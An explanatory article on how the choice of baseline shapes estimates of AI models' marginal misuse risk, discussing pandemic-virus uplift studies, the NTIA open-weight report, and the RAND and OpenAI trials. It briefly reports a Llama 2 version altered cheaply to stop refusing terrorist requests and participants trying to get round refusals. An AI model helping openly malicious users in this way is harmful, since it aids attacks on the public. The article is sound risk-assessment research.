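# Choosing baselines for studies of the marginal risk of AI

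## What is marginal risk, and what does a baseline do?

Marginal risk is the difference between the risk with a given AI model and the risk under a stated baseline. The idea matters most when a developer or government must decide whether to let the public use a new large language model that criminals or terrorists might also use. Cyberattacks and attempts to make biological weapons predate these models, and attackers already have search engines, textbooks and help from other attackers. The total danger is therefore little help in judging one model. Decision-makers need to know how much risk the model adds, and to estimate that, someone has to specify what the world would look like without it.

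That "otherwise" is the baseline: the state of the world from which one counts an increase in risk. Absolute risk is the total level, with nothing subtracted. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, define risk itself as the combination of the likelihood and the severity of harm. Put together:

*marginal risk = risk with the model − risk under the baseline*

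Marginal risk can be negative. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) includes a case about assessing tenders, the bids that companies submit for a contract. In the old process, people assessed the bids together, and in the new one, a person worked with an AI system. Over 200 synthetic cases, the person and the AI system reached inconsistent decisions slightly less often, giving a marginal risk of −0.2%. Since 0.2% of 200 cases is less than one case, about the most the figure supports is that the new process was no worse. The analysts also used inconsistency only as a stand-in for harm, because they had no record of the correct decisions.

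European transport regulation has a principle that in effect limits marginal risk, called GAMAB, from the French for "globally at least as good". *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) explains that under GAMAB a new system must not be more dangerous than the existing state of the art, which means its marginal risk must be zero or less. US aviation instead sets an absolute limit of one in a billion per flight-hour on the probability of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026), most mature safety-critical industries assess risk before and after safeguards against predefined criteria, whereas AI developers increasingly rely on marginal risk and do not agree on a baseline.

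A study can't reproduce a whole state of the world, so it needs a comparator, a condition that stands for the baseline. If the baseline is a world in which attackers have only the web, the comparator might be a control group of volunteers who can search the internet but can't use AI models. Uplift is how much better people do at a task with the model than under the comparator. Marginal risk concerns harm in the world, so estimating it from volunteers' uplift on a task takes a good deal of further estimation.

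Not every paper uses "marginal risk" this way. *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (2025) uses "marginal risks" to mean the cyber threats that AI introduces or amplifies beyond traditional attack methods. This produces a list of threats, not a number calculated by subtracting a baseline.

### Attempts, success and harm

For misuse, where a person sets out to do damage, it helps to take risk apart. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, treat it as a product of three factors, which for misuse come to:

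*risk = number of attempts × chance of success per attempt × harm per success*

They divide the number of attempts further, into the number of people who try and the number of tries each makes in a year, because a model might draw in people who would not otherwise have tried and might also let existing criminals work faster. They break the chance of success into the steps that an attack requires. They then estimate every factor for a world without language models, using historical rates, incident reports and expert review, and ask experts how a model of a given ability would change each one. To test the expert review, they falsified three of the twelve probabilities they gave one cybersecurity expert, and he objected to all three. This result is encouraging for the method, but it comes from one expert in a field with plenty of incident data.

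A typical uplift study provides evidence only about the chance of success. The experimenters recruit the participants, so the number of people trying doesn't indicate how many attackers the model would attract. The study should also cause no harm, so it provides no data for measuring the last factor. Even for the chance of success, the study usually measures only the chance of completing one of the several tasks that a real attack would require.

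The omission can make the estimate too low or too high. Suppose a model raises the chance of success from 5% to 10%, and an uplift study correctly reports a doubling. If the model also doubles the number of attempts and raises the harm per success by half, risk rises sixfold. If nobody with the means to carry out the attack wants to, risk doesn't change. Koessler and colleagues complained in 2024 that developers mostly considered whether a capability *could* lead to large-scale harm and gave little attention to how likely that was. They argue that limits set this way can be too strict because other things may prevent the harm. For instance, malicious actors may have no access to the model, or society may have strengthened its defences.

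The baseline also determines whether a study measures the marginal risk of AI as a whole or of a particular model. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), the companion paper in which the SaferAI researchers apply this method to cyberattacks, uses as its baseline a world with no significant use of AI, or no benefit from it. Its marginal risk is the risk added when all the attackers in a scenario use AI fully, so the figure covers AI as a whole. A developer who wants to know the marginal risk of next month's release needs a baseline that includes the models already in circulation.

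### The baselines on offer

Seven baselines come up repeatedly. An open-weight model, in the sixth row, is one whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify.

| Baseline | What can stand for it in a study | What the result describes |
|---|---|---|
| No help | People working from their own knowledge | What the model adds for an unaided person |
| Internet search | An internet-only control group | What the model adds to public information |
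| Human experts | The scores of trained specialists on the same task | How close the model comes to scarce human skill |
| The developer's previous model | The same tests on the earlier version | What the update adds |
| A competitor's model | The same tests on a rival product | What the release adds to products on the market |
| Existing open-weight models | The same tests on the strongest downloadable model | What the release adds to tools that nobody can withdraw |
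| The world at a fixed past date | Technology of, say, 2023 | What AI development since then has added |

The human expert entry differs from the others because its baseline is a score. Knowing that a model matches that score doesn't tell an analyst how many more attacks would succeed. To estimate that, the analyst has to know how hard it is for an attacker to find an expert. Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that human baselines in model evaluations have to become more rigorous and more transparent before comparisons between people and AI mean much.

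Researchers disagree about which baseline suits a release decision, and sometimes recommend several. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recommends uplift studies that compare performance with and without AI. For the marginal risk of releasing a particular model, it says that other available language models may be a better comparison than the web, but should not be the only one. For open-weight releases, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, ask for comparison with both existing tools and proprietary models, reasoning that a model that only copies what is already cheap and accessible adds little. They also report that most current evaluations do not make these comparisons systematically.

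Choosing a baseline is harder when the world being compared already includes AI. Koessler and colleagues point out that for many AI risks, nobody has settled whether the baseline should include current AI systems and, if so, whether a company's own earlier systems count or only those of its competitors. If each company also counts models that its competitors have yet to release, each can justify reckless behaviour by the recklessness it expects from the others. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* later separated a "pre-AI" baseline, which excludes modern AI systems, from a "post-AI" baseline, which includes the most risk-enabling models already available.

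### One model, four results

An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on the choice of baseline. Suppose that 1% of people who attempt some harmful task succeed with no help, 5% with the internet, 8% with an existing open-weight model, 9% with the developer's previous model, and 10% with the new model.

| Comparator | Success under the comparator | Success with the new model | Ratio | Difference | Extra successes per 1,000 attempts |
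|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 1% | 10% | 10-fold | 9 points | 90 |
| Internet search | 5% | 10% | 2-fold | 5 points | 50 |
| Existing open-weight model | 8% | 10% | 1.25-fold | 2 points | 20 |
| Developer's last model | 9% | 10% | 1.11-fold | 1 point | 10 |

The third column never changes because the model, the task and the people are the same. Depending on the baseline, a developer could truthfully announce a tenfold increase in danger or an increase of about a tenth. Neither figure would be a measurement error. The tenfold figure compares the new model with unaided effort, but almost every attacker has an internet connection. The 1.11-fold figure is right for someone deciding whether to replace the last model with the new one, but it is of little use to someone who doubts that the last model should have been on sale.

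The remaining baselines would give different results. A comparison with 2023 would show at most a 2-fold increase, because people already had the internet then, and a smaller one if that year's models helped them. If trained specialists succeed 40% of the time (again an invented figure), people with the new model succeed only a quarter as often, and "uplift" would be a poor description of that result.

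Moving from no help to the internet adds 4 points, moving from the internet to the open-weight model adds 3, and the last two steps add 1 each, for the total of 9 in the top row. A developer who compares each release only with the previous one will report the last 1-point step but never the 9-point total.

### Ratios and differences

The fourth and fifth columns of the table give different information, and reports of uplift often include only the ratio. Koessler and colleagues show why this is a problem by comparing heart attacks with shark attacks. If both became 5% deadlier, the change in heart attacks would be far worse. With made-up round numbers, if one cause kills a million people a year and another kills ten, a 5% rise means 50,000 more deaths a year from the first and one more death every two years from the second. They conclude that an increase in risk should be stated in absolute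 terms, by which they mean as a difference in deaths or percentage points. This is easy to confuse with "absolute risk" in the sense of the total risk.

Ratios also work poorly in small studies. If no one in the control group succeeds, the ratio is undefined because its denominator is zero. If one person in twenty succeeds without the model and two in twenty succeed with it, the ratio is 2, but one more success in the control group would lower it to 1.

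Ratios can still be useful. Experimenters often have to use a task that is easier or safer than the real one, so the success rates in the study are not those an attacker would face. An analyst who thinks the *proportional* improvement would carry over can apply the ratio to an estimate of the real rate. That is a strong assumption, but it gives the analyst somewhere to start. If a study publishes both success rates, readers can calculate the ratio and the difference, but they can't calculate the difference from "twice as likely" alone.

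### Why the comparison is easier than the total

Williams and colleagues give the usual reason for preferring marginal risk. Catastrophes are rare and depend on context, and there is little evidence from which to estimate their probability, but one can often compare two situations without knowing the absolute probability in either. *MARIA* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) describes the same difficulty for ordinary organisations that want to replace an existing process with an AI system. The correct answers needed to score the old and new processes may arrive years later, cost too much to collect, or never become known. The problem is worst for long-standing systems that everyone regards as safe by convention, because their level of risk may never have been measured.

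The three-factor formula shows what makes the comparison easier. Write *N* for the number of attempts and *H* for the harm per success, and let the chance of success be *p₀* under the baseline and *p₁* with the model. If the model leaves *N* and *H* alone, then:

*ratio of risks = (N × p₁ × H) ÷ (N × p₀ × H) = p₁ ÷ p₀*

*difference in risks = N × H × (p₁ − p₀)*

The two quantities that nobody knows cancel out in the ratio but remain in the difference. The ratio is therefore where most of the effort is saved, but by the heart-attack argument, decisions should depend on the difference. In the internet row of the invented example, success goes from 5% to 10%. With 1,000 attempts a year, the new model brings 50 extra successes a year; with one attempt every ten years, it brings one extra success every 200 years. An uplift study would show the same doubling in both cases. Koessler and colleagues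 accept that where AI worsens an existing danger, someone has to estimate that danger before regulators can set limits on the added risk.

Some critics object to the concept of marginal risk itself. *marginal risk is bs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, attacks the way the concept has become institutionalized and is used to justify unacceptable risks. The discussion there turns to a world with three AI developers. Suppose that each has an independent 80% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance that at least one does so is 99.2%. Without any one of them it is still 96%, so each can claim a marginal risk of 3.2 percentage points even though a catastrophe is almost certain. That figure correctly measures how much the risk would fall if one developer stopped, but it is no evidence on whether the developers' combined activity is tolerable, which is a question about absolute risk.

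### When there is nothing to subtract

All of this assumes that the danger existed before the model, as cyberattacks did. Loss of control, in which AI systems evade human control and cause large-scale harm on their own, mostly does not fit, since it could not happen without AI systems. Murray and colleagues note that their baseline step applies differently to such scenarios because there is no "baseline" in the ordinary sense. A study could set the baseline to zero, but then marginal and absolute risk are equal, the ratio to the baseline is undefined, and the study still has to estimate the total risk. Historical rates don't help either. Ziosi and colleagues list the absence of relevant data among the obstacles to measuring this risk.

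A narrower question may still have a baseline. Tse and colleagues leave loss of control out of their framework for open-weight models because they see no substantial evidence that releasing the weights makes it worse than a proprietary release would. They compare two ways of releasing a model, which is reasonable for choosing between them. A developer deciding whether to build the model at all cannot assume a proprietary release, and so has to estimate the whole risk.

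## Why do regulators ask "compared to what"?

In 2023, researchers led by the biologist Kevin Esvelt at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) published two studies warning that chatbots could help people start a pandemic. Unlike loss of control, this danger has an obvious baseline, which is what people can do with only a search engine. Neither study included a group for that comparison. Critics objected within months, and in July 2024 a US government agency made this kind of comparison the basis of its advice on open-weight models.

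### Two warnings from MIT

*Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, 2023) describes a classroom exercise in which non-scientist students and instructors, in three groups of three or four, spent an hour asking GPT-4 and other chatbots how someone might cause a pandemic. ("Dual-use" knowledge can serve research or cause harm.) They could also use search engines on their own devices. By the end of the hour, the chatbots had named four candidate viruses and directed the groups to published laboratory methods.

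The researchers concluded from this that language models would make pandemic-class viruses widely accessible, even to people with little or no laboratory training, as soon as scientists credibly identified such viruses. That condition matters because they didn't think any of the four candidates was especially likely to cause a pandemic, which they attributed more to gaps in public knowledge than to the chatbots' limits. They described the work as a qualitative exercise without detailed records, and based their account on what each group reported at the end.

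They nonetheless recommended substantial measures. Outside specialists should test every new model larger than GPT-3 before the public gets access. Developers should remove the most dangerous biology papers from their training data. By a preliminary estimate, these are less than 1% of the papers in PubMed. All suppliers of synthetic DNA should screen their orders.

A few months later, Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues (2023) studied open-weight models specifically in *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access*. They asked 17 people, ranging from non-experts to graduate students in synthetic biology, to work out how to obtain the 1918 influenza virus. The researchers chose that virus partly because immunity in today's population makes a new pandemic from it unlikely. Each participant played a terrorist who openly stated his intentions, and questioned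 both the standard version of Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta, and a version modified to no longer refuse such requests. Participants had one to three hours and could search the web.

The standard version almost always refused openly malicious requests, while the modified version almost always tried to help. The researchers then checked the chat logs against a private list of the information someone would need. No participant collected enough of it, although one came very close. All but one of the participants said the modified version had been much more helpful.

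Gopal and colleagues included the instruction to be openly malicious to imitate a future model with near-perfect safeguards, reasoning that even a poorly safeguarded model would refuse a self-declared terrorist. The modified version showed what happens to such safeguards once anyone can download and alter the model. Modifying it cost about $200, while training the original cost several million dollars. The researchers concluded that releasing the weights of more capable models in future would spread the ability to acquire pandemic viruses, however good the original safeguards.

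The researchers proposed a law that would hold developers liable if they released a model's weights, or failed to protect them from theft, and the model then helped to cause a catastrophe above a set threshold, whoever carried out the attack. Developers would have to insure against this liability, and the premium would be lower for a model with no biological capability. The precedent was the liability of nuclear plant owners. The proposal was meant for later models, since the researchers thought that those of 2023 had arguably not yet reached the point where uncontrolled release does more harm than good.

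### What the missing group would have shown

In the classroom exercise, every group had both chatbots and search engines, so the result describes what people can find with the two together. Estimating marginal risk requires subtracting what similar people would have found in an hour with search engines alone, which nobody measured.

The Llama 2 study did compare the model with something, its standard version, but the two versions differed mainly in how often they refused to answer. When the researchers tested them, they found that the standard version had the same capabilities and that its refusals hid them. The comparison therefore shows how much information the refusals withheld, which is relevant to deciding whether to release a model's weights, but not how much that information would have added to a web search. It was also an imperfect test of refusals, because every participant used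 both versions and could use an answer from one to write a question for the other.

Gopal and colleagues wrote that online resources and scientific publications already contained enough information to map out several feasible ways of obtaining the virus, so a sufficiently skilled and patient person could have completed the checklist without a chatbot. A control group would have shown how much of it a novice would complete in three hours of searching.

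The chatbots may not have helped. Llama 2 invented citations and facts, and participants lost considerable time to them. One participant may have fallen short only because the modified version gave inadequate or misleading information at a critical point, and might have done better with a search engine. But all 17 might have found almost nothing without the models, in which case the study understated the case for concern.

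The absence of any full success doesn't settle the matter in the other direction. If each participant had a 16% chance of success, independently of the others, the chance that all 17 would fail is:

*0.84¹⁷ ≈ 0.05*

Zero successes out of 17 is therefore just about compatible with a success rate of nearly one in six, which would be alarming among real attackers.

Other researchers knew at the time that the comparison was missing. *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023), which appeared in the same month as the classroom exercise, called it an open question whether existing language models taught dual-use topics better than search engines. It also gave reasons to expect that they eventually would. A language model can combine many sources, adapt an explanation to a beginner, and raise a point that the beginner didn't know to ask about.

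Gopal and colleagues anticipated the objection that the information was already on the internet, and replied that they had never claimed otherwise. People routinely ask chatbots for things they could have looked up, because it is easier, and they argued that ease and apparent feasibility affect what people do. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks a chatbot adds no risk by repeating public information. But "easier" is also a comparison, and an experimenter can measure how much faster or further people get with a chatbot. The claim about behaviour is harder to test, because recruited volunteers can't show how many people would attempt an attack.

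### The six-step reply

The critics were mostly researchers at Stanford and Princeton. In December 2023, Bommasani, Kapoor and colleagues told policymakers in *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models* that the critical question was marginal risk. (A foundation model is a large, general-purpose model that others can adapt to many uses.) Their baselines were closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private, and older technologies such as search engines. They judged the evidence of biological risk weak because Wikipedia and the US National Academies already published the supposedly dangerous information, and because an attacker would still need equipment, expertise and laboratory experience.

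That argument also has a gap, because public information may still be harder for a beginner to find with a search engine than with a chatbot. In December 2023 neither side had measured the difference. Bommasani and colleagues said that limited evidence did not mean no risk, but argued that policymakers needed better evidence before restricting open-weight models.

Two months later, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, set out what better evidence would consist of. They adapted threat modelling, a practice from computer security in which analysts state who might attack, by what means and with what resources. Their framework has six steps:

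1. **Threat identification.** Name the misuse, the people who would commit it, their resources and their method. A lone hacker and a state agency need separate analyses.
2. **Existing risk.** Describe how much of this harm already occurs without open-weight models.
3. **Existing defences.** Describe what already limits the harm, such as spam filters or criminal law.
4. **Evidence of marginal risk.** Show what open-weight models add, given that risk and those defences.
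5. **Ease of defence.** Ask how readily society could strengthen its defences in response, including with AI.
6. **Uncertainty and assumptions.** State what the conclusion depends on, such as forecasts of future capability or cost.

In spear-phishing, for example, a criminal sends a deceptive email tailored to its recipient. Criminals already do this, and email services already filter their messages. Demonstrating that a model writes convincing emails establishes a threat, but to establish marginal risk, an analyst has to show that more of those emails would get past the filters and deceive people, or that criminals could send many more of them for the same effort. The analyst then has to consider whether better filters would cancel the increase.

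Kapoor and colleagues then scored seven earlier analyses, one for each type of misuse, on whether they completed each step.

| Misuse analysed | Threat | Existing risk | Existing defences | Marginal risk | Ease of defence | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spear-phishing | Full | Partial | Absent | Absent | Partial | Absent |
| Malware | Partial | Absent | Partial | Absent | Partial | Absent |
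| Disinformation | Full | Partial | Absent | Absent | Partial | Full |
| Pandemic viruses, by Gopal and colleagues | Full | Absent | Partial | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Voice-cloning scams | Full | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Full |
| Non-consensual intimate imagery | Full | Partial | Absent | Partial | Partial | Absent |
| Child sexual abuse material | Full | Full | Full | Full | Full | Full |

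Six of the seven analyses clearly identified the threat, but four offered no evidence of marginal risk, meaning the risk AI adds beyond the baseline. Only one completed every step.

The exception, a study of child sexual abuse material, involved no controlled experiment. It estimated that less than 1% of the material on the forums it examined was photorealistic and computer-generated. It traced most of the computer-generated material to one family of open-weight image models and explained how an increase would burden people trying to find real victims. The full score therefore reflected the completeness of the argument rather than the size of the risk, and a study could earn it by observing actual misuse.

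The scores are matters of judgement. The spear-phishing analysis received partial credit because it discussed defences but did not examine how robust existing ones were. The pandemic study proposed liability and insurance but received no credit, because it gave no evidence that these would work. A different scorer might have treated the two alike. The framework's 25 authors also included people from Meta, Hugging Face and EleutherAI, which release open-weight models. The empty cells in the marginal-risk column are still empty, but these are reasons to treat the scores as an argument about evidence rather than a measurement.

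Kapoor and colleagues noted that an incomplete analysis is not necessarily flawed, but it cannot show on its own that open-weight models increase the risk to society. Some of the analysts had not set out to compare open-weight models with anything. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), a summary of the framework for a general audience from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, was harsher. It called the Llama 2 study a "cautionary tale" and pointed out that later studies with internet-only control groups had found no significant advantage for people using language models. It also said that the study's main recommendation was essentially to ban open-weight models. That is a strong reading of a proposal for liability and insurance, though the study did say that avoiding the spread of model weights appeared necessary.

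### Where the critics did find marginal risk

A framework would be of little use to a regulator if it always led to the conclusion that marginal risk is low. Kapoor and colleagues applied theirs in detail to two kinds of misuse and reached opposite conclusions about the marginal risk.

The first was automated vulnerability detection, which means using software to find weaknesses in other software. Attackers had done this for years with free tools, including "fuzzers", which feed a program unexpected inputs until something breaks. Defenders used the same tools to repair their systems, and companies paid outsiders to report flaws. The researchers knew of no evidence that malicious users had successfully automated the work with open-weight models. Keeping a model closed would also offer little protection, since a request to find a bug looks the same from an attacker as from an honest programmer.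 When the researchers showed one flawed piece of code to ChatGPT, a closed system, and to Llama 2, both found the problem. They concluded that the marginal risk was low. Their conclusion applied to the models of early 2024 and assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them.

Non-consensual intimate imagery, meaning sexual images of people made or shared without their consent, also predates open-weight models. People had long made such images with Photoshop, and a bot on the messaging service Telegram had used older techniques to produce more than 100,000 of them. But users could adapt an open-weight model to produce images of a particular person, then share it with people who had no technical skill. They could also easily get round its restrictions, whereas developers of closed image models could block requests for such images. There were also documented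 victims. The researchers judged the marginal risk considerable and plausible defences difficult.

So the existence of an older technology didn't settle either case. Fuzzers and Photoshop both belong in the baseline, but imagery was the only case where the researchers found evidence that open-weight models had raised the risk well above it.

Even strong evidence of marginal risk may not justify a particular restriction. Some policymakers wanted to require licences for models that take very large amounts of computing power to train. Bommasani and colleagues objected that this would miss the problem of abusive imagery, because the image models used to make it take far less. Some of these models run on a phone or a laptop, and developers can't recall copies that people have already downloaded. Kapoor and colleagues therefore favoured action against models tailored to this abuse and against the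 distribution of the images.

### The NTIA's three comparisons

The question reached the US government through an executive order that President Biden signed in October 2023. The order required the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency in the Department of Commerce, to report on open-weight models. The agency invited comments in February 2024 and received 332. Commenters generally agreed that it should analyse marginal risks and benefits.

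NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) counts a risk as marginal only if it meets three conditions. It must be greater when a model's weights are public than when they are private. It must be greater than the risk from other technologies, such as search engines, and from AI models outside the order's definition, which covered models with at least tens of billions of parameters. And it must come from future open-weight models, in addition to the risk from those already released. NTIA considered the last condition most relevant to policies to restrict the release of weights, since nobody can effectively reverse a release.

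The reason for so demanding a test is practical. A restriction on one model prevents only the harm that would not have happened by other means:

*harm prevented = harm if the model is released − harm if attackers use the best remaining substitute*

In the invented example from the previous section, 8% of attempts succeed with an existing open-weight model and 10% with the new one. Out of 1,000 attempts, 100 succeed if the developer releases the new model. If a regulator blocks the release, the attackers use the existing model instead and succeed 80 times, so the restriction prevents 20 successful attacks, not 100.

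The regulator has to weigh those 20 against the benefits lost to the restriction. NTIA credited open-weight models with bringing less wealthy organisations into AI research, reducing a few large companies' control of the market, and letting people use AI without giving their data to someone else. A restriction sacrifices some of these benefits whether or not it prevents any harm. The agency said it aimed to avoid treating open-weight models more strictly than alternatives with a similar balance of risks and benefits.

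A model can pass this test and still be dangerous. If the closed version's safeguards failed completely in the same example, attackers would succeed 10% of the time with either version. Releasing the weights would then not raise their success rate, although both versions would double the 5% rate of internet search. NTIA recognised this problem, saying that the existence of equally unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute an unsafe open-weight model, and that the risks of open and closed models both need managing. Its test identifies what restricting weights can achieve, and other policies have to address the danger common to both kinds of model.

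NTIA's findings on biological, chemical and nuclear weapons are hard to reconcile. The agency first says it is unclear how the information from open-weight models compares with what people can get from closed models and search engines. It then says that no current model, open-weight or closed, offers uplift over public information on the internet. The first, more cautious statement fits the evidence better, particularly because NTIA also warns that earlier evaluations might not cover all the available models. The agency adds that information may not be the main obstacle, since an attacker still has to physically produce the weapon.

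It also found that the marginal risk of cyberattacks was unclear and probably varied with the type of attack and the attacker's skill. It suggested that the largest near-term effect might be on phishing and other forms of deception. Bommasani and colleagues had been less worried about phishing, arguing that the attached malware does the damage and that existing filters and operating systems offer protection against it. The two assessments differ over which step limits attackers, and neither is based on measuring how many more people fall victim.

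NTIA concluded that the evidence could not definitively show either that restrictions on open-weight models were warranted or that they would never be appropriate. Its *Policy Approaches and Recommendations* weighs three options: restrict the release of weights, monitor the risks while building the capacity to respond, or promote openness. The agency chose monitoring, and advised the government not to restrict open-weight models for now, but to collect and evaluate evidence and keep the option of restricting some classes of model later.

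### Who has to prove what?

A regulator who waits for proof of marginal risk may wait too long. NTIA itself explained that researchers mostly study models that developers have already released, so evidence that would justify a restriction might arrive only after the dangerous model is in circulation, when the restriction can no longer work. Soice and colleagues made a related argument about pandemics. They thought the consequences of failure were too severe to rely on safeguards that might improve.

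The two possible mistakes are also unequal, because a government can't undo a dangerous release it has permitted. If it wrongly delays a harmless model, it can still allow the release a year later, losing a year's benefits.

This objection is strong against a requirement of proof, but weaker against the comparison itself. A regulator can accept that marginal risk is the right quantity and still act on an uncertain estimate of it. Let *q* be the probability that a release leads to a catastrophe that would not otherwise have happened, *H* the cost of that catastrophe, and *C* the cost of the restriction. If the restriction would prevent the catastrophe, and the regulator cares only about expected cost, it should restrict the model when:

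*q × H > C*

If a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion and the restriction $1 billion, any *q* above one in a thousand is enough to justify the restriction. No study of 17 people could establish a probability that small, so a regulator who insisted on experimental proof would in effect never act. Such a study also couldn't show whether *q* is one in a hundred or one in a hundred thousand, and at the lower figure the restriction would cost a hundred times as much as the expected harm it prevents. An experiment can inform the estimate of *q*, but someone still has to judge what the experiment can't measure and decide whether it is worse to restrict needlessly or to fail to prevent a catastrophe.

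Kapoor and colleagues did not offer their framework as a complete rule for that decision. They said it provides no way to weigh marginal benefits against marginal risks, leaves out what society loses when a developer withholds a model, and can't address dangers nobody has thought of yet. Stanford HAI likewise warned that minimal marginal risk today is not conclusive evidence about the future.

The main answer to delay is to gather the evidence earlier. NTIA proposed using the most capable closed models as leading indicators, because it expected similar abilities to appear in open-weight models within months or years. If tests showed that a closed model gave novices substantial help beyond what they could find online, the government would have some warning before anyone could download an equivalent. The agency recommended measuring the lag between closed and open-weight models, supporting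 outside research, and compelling audits and disclosures if appropriate. Soice and colleagues had asked for something close to this, but they would have required testing of every large model before release.

The plan depends on closed models staying ahead of open-weight ones for longer than a government needs to run the tests and act on the results. If an open-weight model were the first to have some dangerous ability, governments could not learn of the danger from an earlier closed model, and only tests before the open-weight model's release could provide the evidence in time.

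Governments can take some precautions without waiting for this evidence. Soice and colleagues wanted suppliers to screen all orders for synthetic DNA, and Bommasani and colleagues, who thought the evidence against the models weak, gave stronger screening of customers as an example of a better place to intervene. Screening can stop an attacker whether they learned from a textbook or a chatbot, so a government can justify it by the absolute risk of biological attack without first working out how much any model adds to it.

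## What did the first studies with an internet-only control group show?

In January 2024, the US research organisation RAND and the AI developer OpenAI each published a study with the internet-only control group that both MIT studies had lacked. Both randomly assigned some people to use a language model alongside the internet and others to use the internet alone, then had specialists grade what the participants wrote about carrying out a biological attack. Neither found a statistically significant difference between the groups. In May 2025, the developer Anthropic reported a similarly controlled trial in which people with its new model scored about two and a half times as high as those with only the internet. The company released that model with stronger safeguards.

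### The two studies of January 2024

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes a RAND red-team exercise, in which researchers played the attackers. Twelve teams of three had seven weeks, and up to 80 hours per person, to write an attack plan. Each of the four scenarios had a different attacker, such as a doomsday cult or a private military company. In every scenario, one team had only the internet, and the other two each had the internet and one of two models, which RAND calls LLM A and LLM B. Both models were available in the summer of 2023 and kept their ordinary safeguards.

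Four biology specialists and four security specialists graded the plans from 1 (catastrophic flaws) to 9 (flawless). RAND then combined the two kinds of score:

*viability = √(biological feasibility × operational feasibility)*

This formula penalises a plan that is good in only one respect. A plan that scores 3 in both respects gets a viability of 3, while one that scores 5 and 1 gets only 2.2, although the ordinary average is 3 in both cases.

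| Scenario | Internet only | Internet and LLM A | Internet and LLM B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.21 | 2.87 | 1.98 |
| 2 | 4.32 | 5.11 | 3.24 |
| 3 | 3.57 | 2.37 | 3.24 |
| 4 | 2.99 | 4.22 | 3.37 |
| Average | 3.52 | 3.64 | 2.96 |

The eight teams with a model averaged 3.30, 0.22 points below the internet-only teams' average. The p-value was 0.64, meaning that if the models made no difference, a gap at least this large would appear about 64% of the time. No team produced a plan the graders considered satisfactory.

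The chat logs and interviews suggest two reasons the models helped so little. LLM A refused many detailed questions, and its users went back to Google. LLM B answered more readily, but some of its users lost time checking the answers.

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) reports a larger trial of GPT-4, with 50 biologists who had PhDs and laboratory experience and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group had GPT-4 as well as the internet. OpenAI disqualified anyone in the control group who used generative AI, including the AI answers built into search engines. Participants worked alone for up to five hours on five tasks, one for each stage of creating a biological threat. The graders did not know who had used the model.

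On a 10-point scale for accuracy, the biologists with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher than those without it, and the students with GPT-4 scored 0.25 points higher. The gains in completeness were 0.82 for the biologists and 0.41 for the students. GPT-4 saved neither group any time. OpenAI gave the biologists a special version that answered dangerous questions, while the students had the public version and spent some of their time trying to get round its refusals, so the biologists' larger gains don't show that experts get more out of a model.

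### What such small studies could miss

A p-value of 0.64 shows only that these results are compatible with no effect. They are also compatible with a fairly wide range of other effects, and a confidence interval shows how wide. Some readers nevertheless took the results as proof that the models had no effect. A forum post titled *OpenAI report also finds no effect of current LLMs on viability of bioterrorism attacks* described the RAND report as indicating that language models do not affect people's ability to make bioweapons.

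RAND published p-values without confidence intervals, but anyone can calculate one from the twelve scores in the table. The standard error of the difference is about 0.46 points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of:

*−0.22 ± 1.03, or about −1.2 to +0.8*

The models might therefore have made the plans more than a point worse, or as much as 0.8 points better. An improvement of 0.8 is over a fifth of the internet-only average of 3.52, but it would raise that average only to about 4.3, far below the 7 at which RAND's "satisfactory" range begins. The exercise is decent evidence that these two models, refusals included, did not turn bad plans into workable ones, but very weak evidence that they added nothing.

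Statistical power is the chance that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. Mouton and colleagues wrote that their sample could have detected a change of about 1.0 point. That is roughly the smallest *observed* difference that would have counted as significant. If the models had truly added one point, about half of all exercises of this size would still have produced a smaller difference, which would not have been significant.

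The control group had only four teams, so one unusual team could also change the result a great deal. The internet-only team in scenario 4 used the first page of its plan to dispute the scenario's premise, and got the lowest score of the four control teams. Without scenario 4, the teams with models would have been about 0.6 points behind the control group instead of 0.22. Mouton and colleagues thought that differences between the teams probably mattered much more than access to a model.

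They also had too little evidence on novices, who are the main worry in most arguments about chatbots and pandemics. Two extra teams with little experience of biology or language models used LLM A and LLM B in scenario 3, and their plans ranked last and third from last of the fifteen. No equally inexperienced team worked with the internet alone, so the exercise can't show how much worse these plans might have been without a model. The fifteenth team, whose members were skilled with language models, got the highest score, but its chat logs suggested that this came from careful reading of the scientific literature. Its plan also didn't go through the graders' group discussion, which had lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average.

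OpenAI had more participants but divided its results into many more comparisons. It tested five measures on five tasks in two groups, which makes 50 tests. At the usual 5% level, 50 tests of a useless model would produce two or three "significant" results by chance. OpenAI therefore applied a Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests. With all 50 included, the requirement for each one becomes:

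*0.05 ÷ 50 = 0.001*

None of the differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. OpenAI wrote in a footnote that if it had looked only at total accuracy, it would not have needed this correction and the difference would have been significant.

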